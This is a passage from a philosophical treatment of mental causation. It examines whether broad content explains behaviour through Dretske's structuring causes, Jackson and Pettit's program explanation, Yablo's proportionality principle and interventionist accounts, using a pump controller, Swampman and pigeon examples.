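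Natural selection could take the place of learning in the explanation. Perhaps animals have this reflex because shadows accompanied predators in the past, and animals that flinched left more offspring. This explains why the species consists of animals that flinch, but it is less clear that it explains why this particular newborn does. Similarly, a basketball team that admits only tall players will be full of tall players, but its admission policy does not explain why any one of them grew so tall. It is also disputed whether an evolutionary explanation would help the case for broad content. Buller argues in *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* that the way such explanations mention the environment is consistent with classifying psychological states by what is inside the individual.

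A creature with no history is an even harder case. Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning reduces his body to its elements in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, usually called Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognize his friends. Davidson held that Swampman does not recognize them, because it has never met them, and that it has no thoughts.

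Dretske's account has the same result, because learning has not recruited any of Swampman's states for anything. Ludwig thinks a similar case counts against the account. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still be comfortable explaining what this person did by citing reasons. Ludwig considers the reply that he is assuming what he has to prove, since Dretske denies that such a person has any reasons. He answers that the fact that we can easily imagine the case is some evidence against Dretske.

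Our ability to imagine Swampman having beliefs is not very strong evidence that he would have them, since we can also easily imagine water that is not H2O. The more serious difficulty is that Swampman, like the replica in the replacement argument, would behave just as Davidson would have. We could predict what Swampman does by treating him as if he had Davidson's beliefs, so the success of such predictions does not seem to depend on content that comes from a creature's history.

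Dretske can accept all of this, because he claims that content helps explain why a creature has the brain it has, not how a creature with that brain will move. Davidson reaches for a glass of water partly because, when he was learning, one of his internal states was correlated with water and reaching for water satisfied his thirst, whereas Swampman reaches because a lightning strike gave him the same brain. The trained rat and the rat that the surgeon wired differ in the same way.

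This gives broad content a more limited role in the case of Oscar and his twin. H2O is part of the history that explains why Oscar's "water" thoughts make him reach for a glass, and XYZ is part of the history that explains why his twin's do. But if the two liquids had been swapped throughout their childhoods, both men would have ended up with the same wiring. Their learning depended on having a liquid that quenched thirst and that their brains could register, and both planets had one.

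## Can content explain behavior without itself doing the causing?

By the time a person acts, the learning that wired her brain is over, but her belief still seems to matter. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a way for the belief to matter at that point without itself causing the action. They developed the idea in *Functionalism and Broad Content* (1988) to address how broad content could explain behavior, and generalized it in *Program Explanation* (1990).

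### What is left for a functional property to do?

Jackson and Pettit started from functionalism, which holds that believing a glass contains water is having some inner state or other that plays the right role. Having a state that plays such a role is a functional property. In the pump controller, for example, holding a 1 is having some state or other that is produced by liquid at the sensor and that releases the probe when the tank is low.

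The exclusion argument threatens such properties. If a physiologist listed every event between light entering Oscar's eyes and his arm reaching for the glass, the list would include firing rates and chemical signals, but not the property of having a state that plays the role of a belief. This is awkward for functionalists, because they define mental states by what those states cause.

Jackson and Pettit thought that identifying mental types with neural types does not answer the question. If the belief that there is water in the glass is a certain pattern of neural firing, and that pattern moves Oscar's arm, then the belief moves his arm. This shows that the state filling the belief's role is efficacious, but the question was whether the property of filling that role is. If Ms. Ortiz chairs a committee and lifts a box, then the chair of the committee lifted a box, but being the chair did not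 help her lift it. In the same way, the pattern of firing can move Oscar's arm even if its being a belief about water contributes nothing.

A property can supervene on an efficacious one without being relevant to the effect, so supervenience alone isn't enough to make functional properties matter. Suppose a shelf can hold 50 kilos and collapses under a box weighing 61. Weighing an odd number of kilos supervenes on weight, because two boxes of the same weight can't differ in it. But that isn't why the shelf collapsed, since it would have held a 21-kilo box, which also weighs an odd number of kilos.

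### The flask

Jackson and Pettit needed a closer connection than supervenience, and they illustrated it with a closed flask of water that cracks as the water boils. We can explain the crack by saying that the water was boiling. We can also explain it by saying that a particular molecule struck the glass with enough momentum to break a bond in it. (Real flasks crack under the combined pressure of a vast number of molecules, but the example works the same way if we replace the one molecule with a particular group of them.)

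The molecule's momentum cracked the flask. The boiling made it practically certain that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough to do so, because temperature reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, and in boiling water a great many molecules are moving very fast.

Jackson and Pettit say that a property programs for an effect when its presence ensures that some efficacious property or other is there to produce the effect. A program explanation cites the programming property, and a process explanation cites the efficacious one. They had in mind a computer program, which ensures that a machine will do certain things while the circuits produce them.

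Someone might object that the boiling cracked the flask too. In the 1990 paper, Jackson and Pettit gave three conditions which together imply that a causally relevant property, F, is not efficacious in producing an effect:

1. There is a distinct property, G, such that F is efficacious only if G is.
2. F does not help to produce G, as an earlier link in a chain would.
3. F does not combine with G to produce the effect, as a second contributor would.

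The boiling meets all three conditions. It could crack the flask only through the action of some molecule. It didn't come first and set the molecule moving, as the stove did, because the molecule's motion is part of the boiling. And it didn't strike the glass alongside the molecule, as a spoon might have. The controller's holding a 1 is related to its voltage in the same way, since the 1 neither produces the voltage nor acts on the probe in addition to it.

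The definition also handles the shelf example. The fact that the box weighs more than 50 kilos programs for the collapse, because any weight above 50 would have been enough, but the fact that it weighs an odd number of kilos does not.

### What the molecule's path leaves out

If we knew the exact path of the molecule that broke the glass, we would know how the crack started, but not whether the flask would have survived if that molecule had gone elsewhere. If we know that the water was boiling, we can tell that another molecule would almost certainly have broken it instead. So we learn something from the program explanation that we would not learn from even a very detailed process explanation. The reverse is also true, since we can't tell from the boiling where the crack began.

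Demeter (2002), in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, describes a program explanation as giving modal information, meaning information about what could have happened. It covers a range of possible situations that could each have produced the result, one of which did.

The same goes for Oscar. We learn from the physiologist's list how his arm came to move this time, but not that he would still have reached for the glass if slightly different neurons had fired, or that a thirsty stranger with a very different brain would reach for it if she had the same belief. People who ask why someone did something usually want to know this sort of thing, because they want to know what that person and others will do next.

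A neuron's firing consists in the movements of charged particles, so it may not be efficacious either. If only the properties of fundamental physics are efficacious, then nearly everything people cite as a cause merely programs for its effects. Demeter says that Jackson and Pettit accept that most of our explanations are program explanations, but that they allow a relative use of the distinction. Neurological properties then count as efficacious relative to mental ones, and biochemical properties relative to neurological ones. Likewise, the controller's voltage is efficacious relative to the controller's holding a 1, but it merely programs for its effects relative to the movements of electrons.

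Lacking causal efficacy therefore doesn't count against content in particular. Jackson and Pettit later applied the model to the social sciences, where a rise in unemployment might program for a rise in theft even though each theft has its own thief and motive.

### Four controllers

Broad content seems to fit the model well. When the Earth controller's register represents that there is water at the sensor, and the tank is low, the controller must be in some state that releases the probe. We don't need to know how the register stores its 1. Likewise, Oscar's thirst and his belief that the glass holds water ensure that he is in some neural state that moves his arm. The belief's content depends partly on lakes and rain, but this no longer seems to matter, because the content is not supposed to cause the movement itself.

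The match is less neat if we compare more machines. Suppose the engineers on Earth build an inverted controller, whose register goes to 0 when liquid touches the sensor and which extends the probe when the register is 0. They also build a lamp controller, identical to the original except that its register turns on a warning lamp instead of controlling the probe. The table gives the registers' contents on the causal-informational approach.

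| Controller | Register when liquid is present | What that represents | Probe when the tank is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth original | 1 | water | extends |
| Earth inverted | 0 | water | extends |
| Earth lamp | 1 | water | stays in |
| Twin Earth original | 1 | XYZ | extends |

The inverted controller is a point in favor of broad content. Like the original, it represents water, but it doesn't hold a 1. So we can explain the movement of both probes by saying that their controllers represent water, while citing the register's value would require a separate explanation for each.

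In the lamp controller, the register represents water, but this doesn't ensure anything about the probe. Jackson and Pettit can answer that a state is the belief that there is water in the glass only if it plays the right part in producing behavior. Functionalists can give this answer because they count a state's effects among the things that fix its content, but someone who thinks that content depends only on what a state correlates with cannot.

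The Twin Earth controller is a harder case. Its register represents XYZ, and its probe extends like the others. Representing water ensures that the probe will extend, but so does representing XYZ, and this seems to be because of something the two machines share. Each is in a state that a signal from the sensor produces and that releases the probe when the tank is low. The original, inverted and Twin Earth machines all have this narrow property, but the lamp controller does not.

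Suppose the cracked flask belonged to a hotel. Water's boiling in a hotel's flask also ensures that some molecule will hit the glass hard enough, so by the definition that property programs for the crack, even though the hotel has nothing to do with it. The definition needs another clause to exclude irrelevant details, perhaps that no part of a programming property can be dropped without weakening the guarantee. But that clause would also exclude the register's broad content, because the part that distinguishes water from XYZ could be dropped in the same way.

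A defender can reply that we can easily leave out the hotel, but we usually can't describe Oscar's belief except as a belief about water. That is true, and it is a good reason to keep talking about water, but it concerns how we identify the belief, not what ensures that his arm will move. Jackson and Pettit themselves later argued that some content is narrow.

The narrow property has its own weakness, because citing it explains very little. Explanations that cite functional properties often have this problem, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. If we say that the probe came out because the controller was in a state that releases the probe, we learn little more than that the cause lay in the controller and that nobody pulled the probe out by hand. "It detected water" is a better answer for most purposes, partly because we also learn from it what to look for in the pool.

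### Relevant, or only informative?

Jaegwon Kim thought that programming properties were not causally relevant and could have only informational relevance. By citing them, we convey something about the underlying processes, but the properties themselves cause nothing. Demeter reports that Kim saw no substantial difference between program explanation and his own earlier model, supervenient causation, and that Jackson agreed.

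On Kim's model, one property is a supervenient cause of another if each is fixed by a lower-level property and those lower-level properties are causally connected. For example, when boiling water cracks a glass, the movements of the molecules fix the boiling, the broken bonds in the glass fix the crack, and the movements break the bonds. The boiling is therefore a supervenient cause of the crack. Kim described this as a kind of epiphenomenal causation because all the causal power belongs to the lower level. An epiphenomenon is a by-product with no effects of its own.

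Demeter argues that Kim's model differs from Jackson and Pettit's, mainly in how it handles broad content. Kim's model requires that a thing's properties supervene on the properties of its parts. A belief that depends on the surroundings does not, so the problem Jackson and Pettit set out to solve cannot arise in his framework. Their model, program explanation, needs only a supervenience base that includes both the brain and its environment. Demeter adds that Kim's model, unlike program explanation, requires a bottom level of physics where the real causing takes place. In program explanation, we can draw the line between programming and efficacious properties in different places, depending on our question.

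Demeter shows that the models are different, but the difference does not clearly favor Jackson and Pettit. On Earth, the register's voltage and facts about the pool together fix its content, but only the voltage is connected to the release of the probe. So it is doubtful that, on Kim's model, the register's being about water counts even as a supervenient cause. On Jackson and Pettit's model, its being about water still programs for the movement. Their model may include something Kim overlooked, or it may include too much.

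*Playing Pong with the Mind?* argues that the model counts too many things as causes. In the early video game Pong, players use paddles on a screen to hit a moving dot back and forth. The dot bounces off when it reaches a paddle, but the paddle doesn't push it. The dot is only a patch of light, and the machine's circuits work out where it and the paddle should be and then draw them. Still, the dot's meeting the paddle ensures that the circuits are in some state that will send the dot back. So the model seems to count the meeting as a cause of the bounce, when intuitively it is only a by-product of what the circuits do.

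Jackson and Pettit could reply that a programming property must consist in the lower-level properties that cause the behavior, and cannot merely be an effect of them. Boiling consists in the movement of molecules, whereas the circuits produce the light on the screen, so this requirement would exclude Pong. But Oscar's belief about water consists partly in the state of his brain and partly in his relations to lakes, rain and other speakers, and those relations did not move his arm this morning. If a programming property need only consist partly in the properties that cause the behavior, then boiling in a hotel's flask is a programming property again.

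Kim's charge is less convincing for the boiling itself. If the water had stayed cool, the flask would not have cracked, and turning down the heat would save the next flask. This seems to be a fact about flasks, not about what people find useful in an explanation. The same is true of holding a 1, since an engineer can keep the probe in by resetting the register, whatever the register is made of. Some philosophers take this kind of dependence to be enough for causation. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies treat causes as things that make a difference to their effects, and argue that it is contingent whether a physical property excludes a higher-level one from being a cause.

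It is harder to say the same about the register's representing water in particular. An engineer who wanted to keep the probe from extending could not do it by taking the controller to Twin Earth and waiting until its register came to represent XYZ, because the probe would still extend. So it seems causally relevant that the register has some content that leads the controller to extend the probe, but at most explanatorily relevant that this content is about water rather than XYZ. That conclusion depends on comparing water with XYZ, but if we compare water with an empty pool, the content looks relevant again. Philosophers disagree about which comparison should count. One proposal is to use proportionality, the principle that a cause should contain neither more nor less detail than its effect requires.

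### Programming and structuring

Program explanations resemble Dretske's explanations by structuring causes, since in both cases content explains a movement without triggering it. But a structuring cause, such as a rat's training, comes before the movement. A programming property is present when the movement occurs and ensures that some state with the right connections is there, however that state got its connections.

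When the light comes on, the trained rat and the rat whose connections the surgeon set by tossing a coin both have the functional property of being in some state that produces a lever press. This property programs for the press in both, so the program explanation is the same for the two rats. Their structuring causes differ, because only the trained rat's connections result from a correlation between the light and the food.

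This makes program explanation better suited to questions about timing. Dretske had trouble explaining why the duke stood up when he did. On Jackson and Pettit's model, the duke came to believe at five past three that the queen had entered, and having this belief ensured that he was in some neural state that made him stand. Program explanation is worse suited to explaining why that belief makes him stand at all, because that explanation requires his upbringing.

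The two kinds of explanation also differ in how firmly they are tied to causes. Nobody doubts that training causes changes in a rat's brain, so a structuring cause is a cause in the ordinary sense, though an indirect one. Critics of Dretske dispute whether content is part of that cause or arises too late to be. On Jackson and Pettit's model, the content doesn't come too late, because when Lilian raises her hand she believes that doing so will get the teacher's attention. Critics of this model dispute whether ensuring that a cause is present is a way of being causally relevant.

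Combining the two accounts guarantees only a past connection between content and behavior. If a state represents the light because learning recruited it to produce a lever press, then it was once connected to the press, but it may not be now. If a lesion cuts the connection after training, the state presumably still has the function of indicating the light, so on Dretske's account it still represents the light. But the rat will sit still when the light comes on. Content of this kind programs for the press only in a rat whose connections are intact, and in such a rat the present wiring is enough to ensure the press, whatever the state represents.

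## Does broad content make the difference to what a system does?

Broad content seems to matter to the probe's movement if we compare water with an empty pool, but not if we compare water with XYZ. Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality might help us choose between these comparisons. He introduced it in "Mental Causation" (1992), took up broad content in "Wide Causation" (1997), and summarized the whole argument in "Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations" (2001).

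### The pigeon and the paint chip

Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet paint chip and pecks at it. The chip is colored, red and scarlet, but most people would say she pecked because it was red. She would have pecked at any shade of red but at no other color, so "scarlet" is too specific an explanation and "colored" is too general.

Yablo makes this precise with the idea of screening off:

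x screens off y from an effect e if and only if, had x occurred without y, e would still have occurred.

Sophie would still have pecked if the chip had been crimson, so its being red screens off its being scarlet from the peck. Its being colored doesn't screen off its being red, because she would have ignored a green chip.

The principle also uses an unusual notion of a part. One state is part of another, in this sense, if the other is the same state with further restrictions added. Socrates's drinking hemlock is part of his guzzling it, since to guzzle is to drink in a certain way. The less specific state is therefore part of the more specific one, and being red is part of being scarlet. The proportionality principle is then:

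c causes e only if (i) no part of c screens c off from e, and (ii) c screens off from e everything that c is part of.

Condition (i) rules out causes with too much detail, and condition (ii) rules out causes with too little.

| The chip's being... | Does a part of it screen it off? | Does it screen off what it is part of? | Can it be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| colored | no | no, since Sophie ignores green | no |
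| red | no | yes | yes |
| scarlet | yes, its being red | yes | no |

According to Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* (2024), Yablo was more cautious in 1992. He declined to make proportionality a necessary condition for causation and said only that we should normally prefer the more proportional of two candidate causes.

### Pain and the brain

Yablo first used the principle against what he calls the threat from below, roughly Kim's exclusion argument. He answers that someone's pain is part of the brain state that makes her wince, just as being red is part of being scarlet. The chip's being scarlet was enough for the peck, but that doesn't make its being red irrelevant.

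The pain may even be the better candidate. If the same pain had occurred through slightly different neural activity, the person would still have winced. The pain therefore screens off the brain state, so the brain state fails condition (i). Likewise, in the pump controller, holding a 1 screens off the exact voltage.

*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) objects that pain is not related to the brain as red is to scarlet. One difference is that two specific versions of a general property must be incompatible, as nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over. But it is hard to see why one creature could not have two kinds of nervous tissue that both realized a single pain. The objection matters less to Yablo's 2001 argument, because his notion of a part is wider. It also covers the relation between "red" and "red and round", and shapes and colors are compatible.

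### The same principle against broad content

The threat from within restates the argument from duplicates in terms of the same principle. When Yablo and his twin each hold out a hand for a drink, each has some internal state that would have produced the movement whatever liquid it concerned. This state, which Yablo calls a surrogate, might be a brain state, a piece of syntax or a state with narrow content. The surrogate screens off the desire for water, because with the same surrogate he would have held out his hand even without that desire, so the external detail looks as superfluous as the exact shade of red.

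He could have replied that the twins do different things, since only one of them reaches for water. But he prefers not to rest his case on this, because he wants to show that broad content can cause even the behavior they share, such as reaching out.

Yablo's answer depends on whether the surrogate is part of the belief or desire, because condition (i) forbids only screening off by a part of the cause. He distinguishes thick states from thin ones. A thick state has enough internal detail that a complete surrogate remains when we strip away everything that depends on the surroundings, while a thin state has too little.

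We can describe Oscar as thinking of the liquid in one particular way, as the clear stuff that comes from taps, in surroundings where that stuff is H2O. This thick state includes a way of thinking that his twin shares. The shared part screens off the whole state, so once we take that part into account, the rest makes no further difference to what Oscar does. We can also describe him as believing, in some way or other, that there is water in the glass. A chemist who thinks of water by its formula could have this thin belief, and so could a toddler who thinks of it as what the dog drinks. Oscar, the chemist and the toddler need not share any one inner state, so no part of the thin belief can serve as its surrogate.

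The controllers are a simpler example of the difference between thick and thin states. A controller in the thick state represents water by holding a 1, so holding a 1 is part of that state. The thin state is just representing water, and the inverted controller is in it when its register holds a 0.

The thin belief isn't part of the surrogate either, because the twin has the surrogate without the belief. As Rubenstein puts it in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, neither state is more specific than the other, so the proportionality principle doesn't make them compete. Yablo concludes that proportionality may count against thick states but doesn't count against thin ones.

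This conclusion is too quick, because condition (ii) still applies to thin states. A thin belief is part of the corresponding thick one, so it must screen the thick one off. Suppose Oscar had believed that there was water in the glass only because he read "aqua" on a label, without knowing what the word meant. If we accept Burge's view that people can have beliefs through words they only half understand, he would have had a belief about water, but he might not have reached for the glass. Likewise, the lamp controller represents water and leaves its probe where it is. A thin state passes condition (ii) only if the system would otherwise have been in that state in some way that led to the same behavior. That is usually true of people, who tend to think of water in ways that connect it with drinking. But this is because of how their thoughts are connected internally, and the twin's thoughts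 are connected in the same way.

### A stricter principle and its odds

Yablo thinks that anyone who wants to exclude thin states as well needs a much stronger principle, which he calls superproportionality:

c causes e only if (i) no other candidate cause screens c off from e, and (ii) c screens off every other candidate.

Drawing on Bertrand Russell, Yablo objects that superproportionality would abolish nearly all causes. When a cat pushes a vase off a shelf, the vase's being halfway to the floor screens off the push, since the vase would have smashed however it got there. So, by superproportionality, the push did not cause the vase to smash. Neither did its being halfway down, because its being an inch from the floor screens that off. Russell wanted to discredit the notion of a cause, but Yablo thinks the argument discredits superproportionality instead.

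The two cases of screening off are not quite alike, though. The push contributed to the smash by causing the vase to be halfway to the floor. Oscar's belief about water doesn't cause his surrogate state, because the two are present at the same time. A critic can therefore accept that earlier events are causes even when later ones screen them off, and still ask what the belief's content contributes.

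Yablo also offers an estimate of how often superproportionality would leave an effect with no cause. Suppose n events happen together and each is a candidate for causing e. For any two of them, assume that the chance of one screening off the other is 1/2. A candidate survives a given rival only if it screens off the rival and the rival doesn't screen it off, so its chance of surviving is 1/4. It must survive n − 1 rivals, so its chance of surviving them all is (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that all n candidates fail is then

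(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

The last step treats one candidate's failure as independent of another's, which Yablo admits in a note is not strictly true. At most one candidate can survive, because surviving means eliminating all the others. The candidates' chances of survival therefore add up to n(1/4)ⁿ⁻¹, and the chance that nobody survives is 1 − n(1/4)ⁿ⁻¹. As he says, this differs only slightly from the result that assumes independence.

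| Number of candidates | Yablo's formula | Corrected for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 81% |
| 4 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% |

The assumption of even odds is a bigger problem. Yablo says that any other estimate would only make it more likely that all the candidates fail. This is right if every candidate has the same chance p of screening off any other, since p(1 − p) is largest when p is 1/2. But some candidates are better than others. If A has a 90% chance of screening off B, and B has a 10% chance of screening off A, then A survives 81% of the time, and the chance that neither survives is only 18%. People don't choose candidate causes at random, so the formula may greatly overstate how often superproportionality would rule out every candidate. Yablo allows that the right candidate could survive despite the odds, but replies that to be sure of surviving it would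 have to occur in just the same possible situations as the effect, which is a demanding requirement for a cause.

The controllers give some support to both sides. The probe would still have extended if the register had held a 1 without representing water, as on Twin Earth, or if it had represented water without holding a 1, as in the inverted controller. Each property screens off the other, so superproportionality eliminates both. This is a reason to distrust superproportionality, because an engineer can move the probe by changing the 1 to a 0.

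A third candidate is the functional property of being in a state that the sensor's signal produces and that releases the probe. It screens off both holding a 1 and representing water. Neither of those screens it off, because the lamp controller holds a 1 and represents water but does not release the probe. So the best candidate is a narrow property. A defender of broad content can fairly object that it screens off the others because we defined it partly by its effect.

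### Paris, snack food and a moving ball

So far, Yablo has argued only that broad content need not be out of proportion with behavior. He also describes three ways a broad cause might fit an effect better than any competing internal cause, but he defers the details.

In Yablo's unity model, content groups together internal states that have little else in common. For example, Yablo gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. A narrow belief, such as the belief that he is in a place of wine, baguettes and unfiltered cigarettes, would not cover every case, because he could come to think he was in Paris in too many ways for any manageable description of his inner states to include them all. The model comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wrote about a cat that wants to get onto a particular roof. Quine thought no manageable anatomical description would cover all the states of the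 cat's body that would count as wanting this.

However, it would be strange if so many inner states made Yablo anxious and nothing inside him linked them. Perhaps a street sign, a skyline and an announcement on a train all lead him to the same inner sentence, "I'm in Paris", and this sentence makes him anxious. His twin has an inner sentence of the same form. Yablo's case is stronger if we include other people who dislike Paris, because their inner sentences may have nothing in common with his except that they are about Paris.

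The unity model also needs a limit on which groupings count. Sophie would have pecked if someone had given her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with an electrode. The event of her seeing something red or having one of these things happen to her is less specific than her seeing something red, and it screens that off. The proportionality principle therefore implies that the chip's being red is not why she pecked. According to Rubenstein, Yablo's solution in 2003 was to trade proportionality off against naturalness, which is roughly how far a property marks a real division in the world. Yablo suggests that broad states and internal ones may each be the best of their kind by this measure. Each contains irrelevant detail that we could remove only by moving to something less natural. If so, neither excludes the other, but this would not show that broad content explains behavior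 better than internal states do.

In the matching model, an effect depends on whether someone's internal state agrees with the world, and hardly at all on what the two agree about. Suppose Yablo wins a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. An explanation that listed each belief and the fact that makes it true, such as that salty snacks make people thirsty, would include too much. He would also have won if the host had asked other questions, or if the facts about salt had been different and his beliefs had been different to match. Similarly, the pump with the working sensor succeeds in all six layouts because its register matches the location of the water.

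Winning and drawing up water depend on the surroundings as well as on movement, so in these cases content explains success. Yablo said he wanted to show that content causes the reaching that the twins have in common, and these cases don't show that.

The tracking model comes closer to that. Yablo's first example, from Timothy Williamson, is a man who keeps digging in a mine because he knows that it contains gold. A true belief might not have been enough to keep him digging. If he had inferred it from misinformation that the gold was in one exact spot, when it was somewhere else in the mine, he would probably have dug in that spot, found nothing and given up.

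Yablo's other example is catching a ball. He caught it partly because he saw it a moment earlier. Seeing the ball is a better candidate for a cause than merely having an accurate experience of where it was, because someone who sees a ball is also well placed to keep perceiving it accurately as it moves. An experience that was accurate by chance, such as a well-timed hallucination, would not help him follow the ball.

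These cases work because the effects take time. The argument from duplicates compares systems that receive the same input, but a miner who knows and a miner who was misinformed will receive different inputs as they dig, even if they start in the same internal state. The relation between a belief and the world can therefore affect what someone does later. This is consistent with local computation, since the misinformed miner stops only because of what he sees in the hole. The miners' movements differ, not only how we describe them. But this difference doesn't depend on which substance the belief is about. A miner on a planet with an imitation metal would also keep digging if he knew that his mine contained that metal.

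### Changing the content

James Woodward's theory of causation, interventionism, makes the choice of comparison explicit. It starts from the idea that if X causes Y, we can change Y by changing X. McDonald explains in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* that an intervention on X must change X in a way that breaks its usual dependence on other things, affect Y only through X, and be independent of Y's other causes. X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X and no other variable would change Y.

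Suppose X is what the register represents when it holds a 1, with the possible values "water" and "XYZ", and Y is whether the probe extends. Moving the controller to Twin Earth for long enough would change X, but the probe would still extend. This holds in any background circumstances where the controller responds to both liquids in the same way. So with the local state fixed, interventionism and the argument from duplicates both imply that the difference between water and XYZ causes no difference in movement.

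Suppose the values of X are "represents that water is present" and "represents that water is absent". Normally the content changes along with the local state. When the pool dries out, the register goes to 0 and the probe stays in. If our model includes only the content and the probe, changing the content changes the movement, so the content is a cause. But if the model also includes the register's value, that change alters two variables at once. If we hold the register at 1 and change only the content, the probe still extends.

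A defender of mental causation may object that it is unfair to hold the local state fixed. We can't vary someone's pain while holding fixed the whole brain state that realizes it, so it would be absurd to conclude that the pain does nothing because it fails a test we can't perform. According to *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* (McDonnell 2017), Woodward revised his definition of an intervention in 2015 for models whose variables are logically connected. This is a good defense of pain, but it doesn't easily extend to broad content. Broad content can by definition vary while the local state stays fixed, so we can describe the test, and we know that broad content fails it.

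Christian List and Menzies define causation more strictly. In their 2009 account, which McDonnell sets out, F makes a difference to G if two conditionals are true:

(a) if F is present, G is present
(b) if F is absent, G is absent.

List and Menzies read (a) as covering nearby situations as well as the actual one, so (a) can be false even if F and G both occurred. Suppose another pigeon, Alice, pecks only at scarlet things, and someone shows her a scarlet chip. The chip's being red did not cause her to peck, since the chip could easily have been crimson, which is also red, and she would have ignored it.

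For the pump, let F be that the register represents that there is water at the sensor, and let G be that the probe extends when the tank is low. In nearby situations where the register represents this, the probe extends. In nearby situations where it doesn't, the pool is dry, the register holds a 0 and the probe stays in. Twin Earth is far from any situation likely to arise, so it doesn't count. On this account, broad content makes the difference to what the controller does.

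Suppose the engineers keep controllers from both planets in a shed and install whichever comes to hand. On the teleological view, the nearest situation in which the register doesn't represent water may then be one in which it represents XYZ. The probe would still extend in that situation, so (b) would be false and the content would no longer make the difference. Yet nothing in the installed controller or the pool has changed. It seems odd that what is in a shed could affect whether a register's content causes anything, but the pigeon case is similar, since whether Sophie's chip had to be scarlet depends on which other chips she might have seen.

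### A coin and its sound

A more serious objection to relying on normal conditions comes from a case that Rubenstein takes from Verónica Gómez Sánchez. A coin makes a certain sound when it hits the floor because of its size and shape. The law and the mint ensure that its value reliably corresponds to its size and shape. If this coin had been worth a different amount, it would have been slightly larger or smaller and would have sounded different. The sound therefore depends on the coin's value just as Oscar's reaching depends on his belief about water, but the value does not help produce the sound.

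A coin's value is also relational, since it depends on institutions outside the coin, so the comparison with broad content is uncomfortably close. Perhaps the coin's value doesn't cause the sound because it isn't enough to produce it, since a coin of the same value but a different size would have sounded different. Yablo's condition (ii) seems to give this result if we count the coin's value as part of its having that value and that size. Rubenstein, however, doubts that size and shape are a more specific way of having a value, and reports that screening off does not solve the problem. If we use condition (ii) against the coin's value, we must also use it against the register's broad content, since the lamp controller has the same broad content and behaves differently.

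A defender of broad content could also point out that the coin's value helps explain why the mint gave it that size, which makes the value a structuring cause in Dretske's sense. The value did contribute, but when the coin was made rather than when it fell.

### Do causes have to be proportional?

All these arguments use proportionality to decide whether something is a cause, which may be a mistake. McDonnell argues that if every cause had to be proportional, many of our ordinary causal claims would be false. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but another poison would also have killed him. A dog's bark woke a baby, but a slammed door would have too. If only proportional causes are causes, then Socrates died from drinking some poison or other, not from drinking hemlock, and the bark didn't wake the baby.

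McDonnell also uses a standard case from the causation literature. Suzy throws a rock at a window and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have, and he never misses. Everyone agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window, even though it would have broken anyway. On List and Menzies's account, (b) seems to be false of Suzy's throw and true of "some child's throw", so the cause would be some child's throw. One possible reply is to trace a chain from Suzy's throw to a point on the rock's path, and from that point to the window's breaking. Each link may be proportional, but Suzy's throw is still not proportional to the window's breaking.

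This case supports the claim in *It Is What You Think* that content need not be idle just because the same effects could have occurred without it. Suzy wasn't idle, even though the window could have broken without her. But the comparison is limited, because Billy was only a backup and never threw anything, whereas Oscar's internal state is present whenever he reaches for a glass, and nobody denies that it helps move his arm.

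McDonald defends the strict principle by treating causal claims as relative to a range of alternatives. When we say that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, we assume that the alternative was not drinking it. Given that alternative, drinking hemlock is proportional to his death. Other poisons matter only if the context makes them relevant. McDonnell doubts that our judgments depend on such details, because people agree about these cases without being told the alternatives. McDonald answers that listeners fill in the details in a standard way, as they do in conversation.

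If McDonald is right, we don't have to choose between the two comparisons for broad content. Oscar's belief that the glass holds water is proportional to his reaching when the alternative is an empty glass, but it contains a detail that his reaching doesn't require when the alternative is XYZ. The argument from duplicates relies only on the XYZ alternative, which hardly anyone has in mind when they explain why someone took a drink.

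Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, argues that a cause can have more detail than its effect requires but not less. Dougie wears a hat on weekdays and boots only on Fridays. His calendar shows that it is Friday, so he puts on both. It seems true that he wore the hat because the calendar showed a weekday, and also true that he wore it because the calendar showed a Friday, though any weekday would have been enough. But it seems false that he wore the boots because the calendar showed a weekday, since on a Tuesday he would have worn shoes. Vaassen therefore keeps only the half of the proportionality principle that requires a cause to screen off everything more specific than itself. He supports this by arguing that we care about causes because their effects accompany them in a wide variety of situations. Sophie the pigeon reliably pecks at scarlet things, but she pecks at colored things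 only when the color is a shade of red.

If Vaassen is right, a cause can contain superfluous detail, so the threat from within disappears even for thick states. The fact that the liquid is H2O would be no more of a problem than the fact that the day was Friday. But there would also be less reason to prefer a pain to its brain state, as Vaassen accepts, who thinks that both can be causes of the same effect. His condition is only a necessary one, so meeting it doesn't establish that broad content is a cause. It would also allow us to say that the flask cracked because water was boiling in a hotel's flask, unless we excluded that event as too artificial, though believing that there is water in a glass is at least less artificial.

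Rubenstein distinguishes three views of what proportionality is for, using Davidson's example of a bridge that collapses when a bolt snaps suddenly. Suppose the bridge would also have collapsed if the bolt had snapped slowly. On the metaphysical view, the claim that the bolt's snapping suddenly caused the collapse is false. On the epistemic view, the claim is true but explains the collapse less well than saying that the bolt snapped. On the pragmatic view, the claim is true, and its only fault is that a listener will wrongly assume the suddenness mattered.

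McDonnell takes the epistemic view and concludes that proportionality can't answer exclusion arguments, because those arguments are about causes, not explanations. The same reasoning weakens the argument that Oscar's belief about water didn't cause his reaching because H2O is irrelevant to the reaching. If a cause can contain irrelevant detail, that irrelevance shows only that there is a better explanation, which mentions what he and his twin have in common. For ordinary purposes, that explanation is harder to state than "he thought it was water."

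On the pragmatic view, even this criticism fails. When someone in a kitchen says that Oscar picked up the glass because he thought it held water, nobody will infer that he would have refused XYZ. On a spaceship that carries both water and XYZ, the same remark might mislead a passenger into thinking that Oscar could tell them apart.

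## Can content matter to a computation that does not respond to it?

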